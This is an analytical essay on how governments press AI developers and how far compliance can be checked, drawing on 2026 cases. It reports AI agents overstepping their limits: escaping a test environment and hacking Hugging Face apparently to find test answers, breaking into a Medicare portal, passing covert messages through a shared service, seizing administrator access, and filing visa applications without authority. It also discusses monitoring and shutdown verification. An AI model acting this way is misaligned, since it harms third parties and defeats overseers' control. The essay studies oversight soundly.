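There is very little public evidence on whether the government's testing was worth the delay. Altman said on the day of the launch that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but he did not describe any. They may have closed a dangerous gap in the safeguards, or they may have concerned the customer list. In its report on the clearance, Axios named CAISI as the tester but cited no published result and gave no threshold that the model had to meet. OpenAI had promised to publish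 a fuller set of evaluations with the public release, but the company's own tests can't show whether the government's were worth waiting for.

The evidence on Fable 5 is only slightly better, and it comes from Anthropic. The company reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic described CAISI's view accurately, the government's own testers thought the original safeguards were already very good, which weakens the case for keeping the model from the public for 19 days. CAISI could correct any inaccuracy by publishing its results.

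One drawback of the delays was that security teams outside the approved lists could not use either model to look for flaws in their own systems, though attackers could not use the models either. No one has shown that holding back GPT-5.6 prevented an attack, and this would be hard to show because there would be no attack to point to.

Altman said he was content for the government to test new models "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". Thirteen days was fairly quick, but without published results or criteria, a rival preparing a release in July could not learn from OpenAI's experience what tests its model would have to pass.

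## Can requests reach research and safety work inside AI companies?

When OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the public could see that the model wasn't on general sale. Later that year, American officials reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop a line of research, and the White House got six technology companies to promise new controls on their own models. But a company can stop research or add controls, or fail to do so, without anyone outside noticing.

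### The request to pause cryptography research

Cryptography, the mathematics of scrambling information so that only the intended reader can unscramble it, protects bank transfers, private messages and military orders. On 3 December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, except for work by a small team in touch with the agency. HeadTopics' *KI-Forschung an Kryptografie*, a German news summary, describes the teams as strictly separate. Some research would therefore continue, hidden from most of each company's staff but not from the NSA.

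The NSA apparently made the request some weeks before the Times reported it. Faisal places it before rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher, and *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) places it before the NSA's public warning of 2 December. The Times relied on unnamed sources and had no confirmation from the NSA or either company. Faisal noted that nobody outside knew whether the companies had complied.

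It is unclear how many newspapers had the story independently. Cornelißen writes that the Financial Times reported the same request, and the Turkish newspaper Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) also credits the Financial Times, among others. But Faisal says the claim rests on a single outlet. Sina Finance's summary of the Financial Times story, *英媒：AI巨头研究成果引发美安全局的加密警告 但未攻破RSA* (2026), covers the discoveries and the companies' cooperation with the government but does not mention a pause. Later articles may have merged two stories that appeared on the same day, one about the request and one about what had alarmed the agency.

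A named official has confirmed the discovery that prompted the alarm, but not the request. According to the Financial Times, the NSA issued its public warning because of unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the findings said the work did not break RSA-2048, the standard that protects much of the web, online banking and email. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the newspaper that the discovery was new and valid, and that it affected other algorithms in use today but posed no immediate danger.

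There were good reasons to ask for a pause. One of the Financial Times' sources said that publishing details could help attackers, and a secret is easier to keep in a small team. OpenAI seems to have had similar worries. Faisal relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, about an instruction that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave in mid-November. Researchers were no longer to use the company's AI for mathematics that might reveal a way to break cryptography. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

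But research that finds weaknesses in old encryption can also test its replacements. The government wants everyone to move to "post-quantum" standards, which resist attacks from both ordinary computers and the quantum computers now in development. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on a quantum algorithm for attacking the mathematics behind two of these standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic stressed that the work was theoretical, and one of the Financial Times' sources called it no big deal. But a more serious flaw would cost much less to fix if researchers found it before banks and hospitals finished installing the new standards.

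The small team could still look for such flaws. The NSA would then learn of them before most of the people who rely on the standards. Because the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, it could have a reason to keep a flaw secret. In this case it warned the public but did not name the algorithms at risk.

### How serious did officials say the threat was?

The NSA issued two statements on 2 December that differ in tone. In the one it issued alone, it said that the threat, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, was "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. It told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger standards. In the other, issued with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, it said that recent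 AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, quotes both.

An agency could reasonably say that nothing is broken yet and still want everyone to start upgrading at once, because encryption has to last as long as the secret it protects. Suppose messages must stay secret for ten years and attackers will learn to break their encryption in eight. Attackers who copy a message sent today will be able to read it two years too soon. If the sender takes three years to upgrade, they will be able to read the last messages sent under the old system five years too soon.

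Readers still couldn't tell from the statements how worried to be. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that officials had briefed his firm on something that was "a big deal", but that he couldn't yet give all the details. Joseph Hall, of the cybersecurity company Quantum Secure Encryption, thought the government was not issuing a dire warning. A day later, Brumfiel and McLaughlin (2026) reported in *NSA and AI companies say data encryption is at risk* that the cause of the alarm was still unclear. According to Sabah, even the technology companies that officials had briefed asked for more detail.

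According to an Associated Press article carried by WSOC-TV, OpenAI, Anthropic and six other companies issued their joint statement backing the official guidance late on 2 December. The Times story appeared later. The guidance concerned the encryption that organisations use. Endorsing it did not commit OpenAI or Anthropic to any limit on what their own researchers could study, so the joint statement is not evidence that they agreed to a pause.

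### What could outsiders check?

Outsiders could check whether companies were following the public advice. Cloudflare moved its target for fully switching to post-quantum encryption from 2029 to the end of 2027, citing AI-accelerated research. Cornelißen lists the stages in Cloudflare's timetable, including issuing post-quantum certificates in early 2027, and notes that customers can see on a dashboard how much of their traffic is already protected. Tailscale, which makes software for private networks, released a version that adds a second, post-quantum key to each connection if both devices have the update. An attacker would have to break both keys to read recorded traffic. Users can check which version they have.

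The government's advice may not have caused these changes. Tailscale could hardly have built its feature in the days after the warning, and Cloudflare was already upgrading its systems. But outsiders can at least see whether a company makes the upgrade.

Almost nothing about the reported research pause could be checked. Nobody had officially named the algorithms at risk. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer, suspected 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family. Reports that RSA-2048 was safe were consistent with his guess but did not confirm it. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning did not concern Anthropic's published work, but would not say which companies had reported the new weaknesses.

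The few visible clues about compliance are ambiguous. Anthropic may have continued its research after the NSA's request, since its four papers probably came out later, but researchers often publish months after finishing their work, and the agency may not have minded theoretical results. Chen's instruction at OpenAI may not have been a response to the NSA, because Cornelißen writes that OpenAI had walled off its cryptography research before the NSA asked. If OpenAI did less of this research in December, an outsider could not tell whether the NSA had anything to do with it.

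The NSA would know more than the public, but perhaps not enough. If the companies set up the small teams, the agency could follow those teams' work, but it could not tell from this whether anyone else in the company was still working on the subject. To find out, it would need records of which employees had run which models on which problems, or an employee willing to tell it. A firm could also promise in good faith to stop without knowing what all its researchers were doing, especially if an ordinary mathematics project turned out to have uses in code-breaking.

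This affects whether the firm complies. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a pause would cost a company $20 million. If officials found out that it had not paused, there would be a 20 percent chance of retaliation costing it $300 million, an expected loss of $60 million. The company would therefore pause if officials were certain to find out. If they had only a one in four chance of finding out, the expected loss would fall to $15 million, and the company would do better to agree to the pause and secretly continue the work.

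Secrecy also makes coordination harder. OpenAI can see whether Anthropic is delaying a product launch but not whether it has paused research, so each company has to trust the other or rely on the NSA to tell it the truth. A public pledge might help, since employees could object if their employer broke it, but attackers would also learn that there was something to look for.

The companies may have complied anyway, because they had made the discoveries themselves and could judge the danger without relying on the NSA. Chen's warning suggests that OpenAI's leaders were already alarmed. A request for a secret pause probably works best with a company that already partly wants to stop, and the NSA would be much less likely to persuade one that thought the danger was exaggerated.

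### Asking Anthropic to help after the visa applications

Officials have also asked an AI developer to deal with the consequences of its agents' behaviour. After Anthropic's AI agents submitted visa applications, Jay Clayton, who leads the administration's AI task force, said the government "immediately told Anthropic" to help the bodies affected.

"Told" is stronger than "asked", but an official can tell a company to do something without the legal power to make it obey. Anthropic would have had good reasons to help anyway. The bodies affected could have complained publicly about a refusal, and the Commerce Department had forced two of the company's models off the market earlier in the year.

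People outside the company can tell whether it complied with a request like this, unlike with a research pause, because the affected bodies know whether Anthropic contacted them and whether its help was useful. They can also best say how quickly the company acted, since Clayton's "immediately" describes the government's speed. They are less able to say whether Anthropic found every application its agents had submitted, because an office that received one without realising an agent had sent it would have no reason to complain. To check, officials would need to compare Anthropic's logs with the records of the offices that receive applications.

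### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the *White House Accord*, a voluntary commitment on how they supervise their own models. The six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, whose AI business makes the Grok models. The Accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. It relies on four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor models in critical areas, so that they do not get into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways.
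- An internal team monitors the safety of the models.
- An external auditor does the same from outside the company.
- An independent committee of the board reviews whether the company is keeping to the Accord.

In principle, the internal team, the auditor and the board committee can each catch something that another misses. For example, the auditor might notice that the team has stopped testing a certain kind of behaviour, and the committee can ask why. However, the company employs the team, pays the auditor and draws the committee from its own board. These people may do their jobs well, but a developer that wanted an easy audit could look for an auditor likely to give it one.

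Clayton's task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for following up on the Accord. Some of its members met representatives of all six companies on 3 December, 65 days after the signing. CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, reports the dates that the White House announced afterwards.

| Deadline | What the companies said they would do | What would count as a breach |
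|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Having no team or no auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls | Making no announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Having no such standards |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance | Hard to say, because a company could miss the date and still have aimed to meet it |

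Companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work with nothing definite to audit against. The board committees have the same deadline as the standards. At their first meetings they may be able to check that the standards exist, but they will have little evidence of whether the controls work. None of the four deadlines is for an audit report.

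### How a meeting can turn a pledge into an expectation

Dates still make inaction easier to prove. In October a company that had done nothing could say it was working on the Accord, and nobody could have proved it wrong. On 1 January a journalist can ask the same company for the name of its auditor. If it has none, it has missed a deadline the White House published and can't easily claim to have misunderstood what the Accord required.

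The meeting also brought the six companies together, as the bank rescues of 1998 and 2008 had done with the bankers, so each company knows that its rivals have accepted the same dates. If five of them name an auditor and one doesn't, officials can put pressure on the sixth without a penalty clause by holding another meeting and asking it to explain. A company that wants to refuse also has to do so openly, after agreeing to the same thing in December.

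Officials can fall back on other powers. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it could reimpose export controls if the company broke its promises about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A voluntary accord doesn't remove that power, even if nobody mentions it at a meeting. A developer that misses a deadline may also expect officials to be less receptive when it brings its next model to Washington. However, the department would still need a lawful basis for an order, and the lack of an auditor would not by itself provide one.

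A company could also get into legal trouble by lying about what it had done. If it falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, for example, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat the announcement as deceptive. The offence would be the false statement, so a company that hired no auditor but stayed silent would be safer.

It is harder to say what counts as a breach once all the dates have passed. A company could hire an auditor, refuse it access to the most capable models and still meet the December deadline. A company could also meet every deadline and still find that its agents had submitted visa applications without authority, which is roughly what the internal controls are meant to prevent. It could argue that the controls had worked because they detected the problem, officials could argue that they had failed because the applications went out, and the dates agreed on 3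 December would not settle the disagreement.

The government also used the meeting to calm fears about encryption. On the day the Times story appeared, the White House said, according to CNA, that the companies had joined task-force members in repeating the assessment that the recent discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The White House could therefore present OpenAI and Anthropic as agreeing with its view of the danger, while neither had publicly said whether the NSA had asked it to stop looking for more such discoveries.

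### Which requests can anyone verify?

How easily outsiders can verify compliance depends mostly on what officials ask for, and much less on how firmly they ask.

| Request | What outsiders can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back a release | Whether the model is on general sale | Who already has it, and what the tests found |
| Upgrade encryption | Software versions and the protection on a connection | Whether the company has upgraded its internal systems |
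| Repair harm to others | Whether the known victims received help | Whether the company found every victim |
| Hire an auditor | The auditor's name, if the company announces it | How much the auditor can examine |
| Run internal controls | An incident, if the controls fail badly | Whether they work the rest of the time |
| Pause research | Almost nothing | Whether anyone is still doing it |

The differences also affect how soon the public learns of a request. OpenAI acknowledged the request about GPT-5.6 when the preview began, since it could hardly have released a product to about 20 customers without explaining why everyone else had to wait. A company doesn't have to tell its customers why it reassigned a few mathematicians. If nobody had spoken to the Times, the public might never have heard of the NSA's request.

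Requests that are easy to verify aren't always the most useful. A government worried about a dangerous discovery gains little from a delayed product launch if the research continues and someone steals the result. Officials may still prefer to ask for a delay, or for an auditor by a certain date, because they can show that the company complied. The December milestones tend to favor steps that are easy to verify. A company can prove that it has appointed people and written standards much more easily than it can prove that its models are under control.

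An auditor could make internal controls easier to verify if it can test the models itself and publish at least some of its findings. For example, it could run a model in a copy of a company's systems and record whether the model tried to access anything off limits. An auditor could also help verify voluntary pauses, such as OpenAI's suspensions of training in 2026, which outsiders learned about mainly from the company. Training a large model uses so much computing power that an auditor with access to the records would probably notice if training continued.

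A pause in cryptography research would be much harder to audit. A few people can do a lot of mathematics with a model the company already runs for millions of customers, so the computing records might show nothing unusual. The auditor would have to look at what researchers were asking the model and know enough about the secret discovery to recognise related work. The auditor could publish very little, because attackers would learn where to look from a detailed account of what the company had stopped studying.

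## What can governments obtain from AI developers based abroad?

When the US Commerce Department wanted to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026, it sent a letter threatening criminal penalties. Canada, Japan and Australia could not have done the same. Many frontier developers keep their senior staff and most of their computers in the United States, and they don't need a foreign licence to train a model there.

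A foreign government influences AI developers mainly by controlling access to its market. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later with an age check and clearer privacy information. The authority used a formal power, but a company will take a request more seriously if it thinks a similar order could follow. Ministers can also blame a company in public, which takes little effort and may worry its customers in other countries, or threaten to pass a law or use an existing one.

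### India and Japan ask about products on sale

India's attempt to control access to its market lasted two weeks. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described his policies that way. On 1 March the technology ministry issued an advisory asking platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. It mentioned penalties for breaking India's information-technology law, although that law did not clearly require permission to release a model.

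Start-up founders and investors objected because the advisory seemed to cover small Indian companies as well as Google. Three days later Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, said that only large platforms would need permission. On 15 March the ministry issued a new advisory that dropped the permission requirement but still asked companies to label unreliable models.

Google said it had worked quickly to fix the problem with Gemini's answer. On 12 March it announced that Gemini would decline some questions about India's coming election. But in December 2023 Google had already announced similar limits for elections elsewhere, so the advisory probably had little to do with the decision.

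Japan made a narrower request in October 2025. OpenAI had just released Sora 2, which makes short videos from written descriptions, and users were making clips of famous anime characters. Rights holders who objected had to tell OpenAI to exclude their characters. On 10 October Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for intellectual property and AI strategy, said the government had asked OpenAI not to do anything that might infringe copyright. Another minister, Masaaki Taira, suggested the government could use Japan's new AI law if the company didn't cooperate.

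That law sets no penalties. It lets the government investigate harm from AI and then give a company guidance or advice, so Japan was largely threatening to make another request that OpenAI could lawfully refuse.

OpenAI had changed its position a week before Kiuchi spoke. On 3 October Altman wrote that rights holders would get more control over their characters, under a system closer to asking permission first, and he praised Japan's creative work in particular. The request may have helped hold the company to this promise, but complaints from rights holders around the world probably had more effect. The request also did not settle the dispute over training, and later that month a Japanese anti-piracy group was still asking OpenAI to stop training on its members' works without permission.

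### Canada summons OpenAI

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account the previous June, after its checks for violent use flagged it, but had not told the police. The Wall Street Journal revealed this ten days after the shooting.

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, contacted OpenAI that weekend. "I have summoned the senior safety team from OpenAI", he told reporters on the Monday, according to TAG24's *Canada summons OpenAI leadership to explain failure*. He met them in Ottawa the next day, although no law obliged them to come. Castanet's *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. shooting incident, minister says* reports that Solomon wanted them to explain how the company decides which cases to pass to the police. He would not say whether the government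 planned to regulate chatbots, but insisted all options were on the table.

OpenAI said that it tells the police only when a user seems to be planning a credible or imminent attack, and that these chats had not met that standard. After the meeting, Solomon said he was disappointed that the company had offered no substantial new safety measures. Later that week, OpenAI wrote to him that it had relaxed the standard and would now report such an account.

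Canada therefore got a new policy from OpenAI in under a week. The change placed little burden on OpenAI, since reporting more accounts doesn't delay a product, though police may visit some users over a piece of fiction. Outsiders can't easily check how the company applies the policy, because they never see the accounts it decides not to report.

Solomon got less information than he might have expected. In September, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described to the shooter how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT interactions* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Solomon had not known about the specific conversations. OpenAI had given the police information about the shooter's use of ChatGPT, and the police may have had good reason to keep it confidential. Still, the minister was learning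 important details from a magazine seven months after he summoned the company.

British Columbia turned to the courts, hiring law firms in Canada and the United States in July (Hitchins, 2026, *Government to pursue legal options against OpenAI, retains counsel*). Families had already sued in California (AFP, 2026, *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*). The province's premier, David Eby, accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation and blamed it for 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to the shooting, which he said the province intended to join (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

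A court can make a company hand over documents, which Solomon could not do, but the families who sued in California have to rely on an American court for this.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company told nobody in Australia for another four weeks. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Altman in early September, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

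On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff found the message about 36 hours later, and news of the breach took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament.

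The documents show that officials struggled to deal with a company whose experts were abroad. Australia's signals-intelligence agency contacted OpenAI's local team on 16 September to find out what the agent had done, but a call with the security team in San Francisco had to wait until the following week. Meanwhile, a ministerial aide wondered whether OpenAI would announce the breach first. Garrett McDonald, the head of security at Services Australia, said he would "seek agreement" that the company would publish nothing without mutual consent.

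Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on 24 September. OpenAI may have agreed to let him announce it first, or may have been in no hurry to do so. By then Albanese had spoken to Altman and expressed "extreme concern", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He said publicly that the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government. The criticism was fair because OpenAI's email came 83 days after the breach, although the government's own staff were also slow.

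A parliamentary committee then questioned the company in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The committee had no practical way to compel a witness who stayed in California. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI would now notify the victims of a breach immediately, even before it had all the facts. The company had also begun monitoring its models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use.

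There is some evidence that the company kept its word. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's claim that OpenAI alerted the New South Wales government within 48 hours of another hack the week before. That is much faster than 83 days, and the state could deny the claim if it were untrue. But it is one case, and it came days after a national scandal.

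Australian pressure was only one reason for the change. OpenAI had started looking for other incidents after its agents attacked Hugging Face, an American AI company, in July. By early October it had informed more than 100 organisations around the world, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. AI developers also wanted Australia to relax its copyright law so that they could train on books and music, and defying Australian politicians over Medicare was unlikely to help OpenAI get that change.

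Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. Governments can't press a developer about a problem they don't know exists. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to do so, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

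On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and promised a bill in 2027, with a regulator that could impose significant penalties. But one recommendation asks the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", in the wording of Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that none of the 18 creates a duty to report or sets a start date. The government was also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent such conduct. OpenAI was not expected to face any penalty for the Medicare breach. The federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

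The case also shows a limit to what governments can achieve by threatening to restrict market access. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Even if Australia had banned ChatGPT in May, the agent could still have broken into the portal in June. A ban after the break-in would punish OpenAI, but Australian users would lose the product too.

### What China can ask of its own companies

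China's regulatory talks, or *yuetan*, look much like Solomon's summons, except that officials usually have power over a Chinese company's staff, servers and permits. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers must register public AI models that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before release. A developer that ignores the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, may soon need its approval for another model.

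The talk with ByteDance in December 2025 concerned an assistant that could operate other companies' apps on a ZTE phone. That month ByteDance said it would stop the assistant from using financial apps and restrict its use in some games. The talk may not have been the main reason for these limits, since WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, had already logged some users out when the assistant tried to use it.

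Informal instructions can be much more costly. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering one model of Nvidia's AI chips. According to the report, several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of these chips and then told their suppliers to stop work.

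Less than two months earlier, the regulator had summoned Nvidia, an American company, over suspected back doors in a different chip. Nvidia publicly denied that its chips had any. The two requests differed in other ways besides the firms' nationality, but China seems to have got a substantial sacrifice from its own companies and only a denial from the foreign one. It would have even less influence over OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't offer their models in China.

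Even at home, the formal rules may not cover every emergency. Zhang and colleagues note that these rules mainly address harmful content and security failures rather than catastrophes. Officials worried about a dangerous unreleased model might therefore still start with a talk, and the company would have little reason to think it could refuse.

### The White House asks developers to make Britain wait

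Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading developers have let it test models before release, though no law requires them to. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Politico relied on a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, both unnamed, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

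*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June. The senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, which is a reasonable aim if a model can find flaws in those systems. The official also gave a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

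Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It had not given the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it described as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. But the company declined to comment on the request, so it may have had other reasons for not giving the institute access.

OpenAI's position is less clear. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee earlier in September that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. His statement and the American official's could both be true, because the US government may have tested Astra first.

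enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico story, describes the companies' choice as one between withholding models from the institute and displeasing the White House. It was not a close contest. Britain could express disappointment, but the Commerce Department could issue another order like the one Anthropic received in June. Giving a British agency access to a model is exactly what such an order could forbid. In terms of the decision rule, *L* was far larger on the American side.

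The British government played down the problem, saying that the institute was still working closely with the United States and both companies. It said of AI's risks that "no country can tackle them alone". The timing was awkward because, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had spent that week at the United Nations promoting the institute as a leader in AI safety.

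If a developer asks the institute to wait until the voluntary American review ends, the delay can do almost as much damage as a refusal. If the review takes its full 30 days and the developer launches the model the next day, the institute gets no time to test it before release. The institute can still find dangerous behaviour after the launch, but the developer would then have to fix a product that people are already using.

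Britain could pass a law requiring developers to let the institute test models before selling them there. This would help with ordinary releases, since few companies want to give up British customers. It would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which was available only to American organisations, or to an internal agent like the one that broke into the Medicare portal.

An agreement with Washington looks more promising, because only the US government can withdraw its request. In return, Britain can offer the institute's help with testing. Anthropic used the institute to help test Fable 5's safeguards before releasing the model in June, and American officials could benefit from a second opinion too. But an agreement without legal force would leave Britain depending on the goodwill of both the White House and the companies.

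Australia may face the same difficulty if it sets up its planned regulator. Albanese wants the regulator to evaluate AI models independently, and Parliament can require a company to submit a model before selling it to Australians. But if the White House asks the company to delay submitting it, Australia may have to choose between making its citizens wait for the product and letting them use it untested.

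## Could requests contain a fast-moving AI emergency?

In most of the 2026 cases, officials could wait days or weeks for a company to answer. In an AI emergency, they might have only hours. To contain one, people have to detect the problem, decide what to do, reach whoever can act, get them to comply, verify that they have, and sustain the restriction until the danger passes. A request can help at each step, but only once someone knows whom to ask, which took nine days in July 2026.

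### How OpenAI learned that its own agents were the attackers

That month OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI says they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's later analysis found that the hacking began on 9 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Once the agents could run commands on one machine, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

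Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to one of their own cyber tests. On 20 July they compared findings with Hugging Face and found that both companies were investigating the same stolen credentials. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out that OpenAI told the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had.

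The first known contact with the government therefore came from Hugging Face. It is unclear when OpenAI first told officials. On 23 July a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed on OpenAI's disclosure, according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. Combs (2026) reported the same day in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI had declined to comment.

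Officials could not have asked OpenAI to stop the attack while it was happening, because nobody knew OpenAI was involved. But after Hugging Face's report, they could have asked every frontier developer to search its records for contact with Hugging Face. OpenAI might then have found the link before 20 July. The break-in was over by then, but there was still danger, since on 19 July other agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. A request suits this kind of search because investigators would struggle to get a warrant against a company they had no reason to suspect.

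People inside OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to agents that were using a shared software service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of that service, so they took it offline and replaced it. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI has conceded some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

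A standing request to report escapes would have helped in May only if the team that saw the first one had recognised its importance. As late as 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages to one another. An outside review largely did not cover these earlier events. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

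Nine days may even be quick. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several similar cases from 2026. Anthropic found that its models had hacked three organisations only after reviewing 141,000 test runs. Google disclosed in September, after a newspaper asked, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies the previous May.

### Who decides, and who answers the phone?

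Detecting a problem doesn't settle whether it is bad enough to stop anything. In principle, a stop is worthwhile when

*q* × *H* > *C*

where *q* is the chance that the danger is real, *H* is the harm that stopping would prevent, and *C* is the cost of stopping. Suppose, with invented figures, that the harm would be $200 million. Halting an internal test for a day costs $1 million, so it makes sense if the chance of real danger is above 0.5 percent. Taking a popular model offline for a day costs $50 million, so it makes sense only above 25 percent.

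A company and a government will often disagree about where to set these thresholds, even if they agree on the facts. If the company would bear only $20 million of the harm, it would not halt the test until the chance of harm reached 5 percent. Officials are biased toward stopping too early, because they don't pay for the stop.

Companies can decide much faster than governments. Under rules that OpenAI adopted after the attack, its monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, the company expects staff to pause the work if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. If the rules work as intended, the work could therefore stop within about an hour. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But an alert doesn't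 guarantee a pause, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue.

A government request is therefore most useful when the company doubts the danger or lacks information that officials have. Even then, it has to reach the right person. In June, Anthropic and the administration gave conflicting accounts of whether officials could reach the company's chief executive on a Friday afternoon. OpenAI's warning about Medicare sat in an Australian agency's mailbox for 36 hours. The chief executive may not be the best person to call, since the staff on duty are the ones who can end a test. They need to know in advance that they are allowed to act on an official's call, and how to verify that the caller is an official.

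### What companies stopped when they chose to

Frontier developers can stop some of their work quickly. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. Later that day, they blocked all runs of the cyber test. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the research model and its close relatives, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the research model. Staff then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July.

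If officials had asked OpenAI for a complete shutdown on 20 July and it had sincerely agreed, its assurance that everything had stopped would have been wrong for nine days. Outsiders can verify little about a research pause, and in this case the company itself did not have a full list of what was running. Officials cannot verify that a developer has stopped every copy of a model unless the developer knows where all the copies are.

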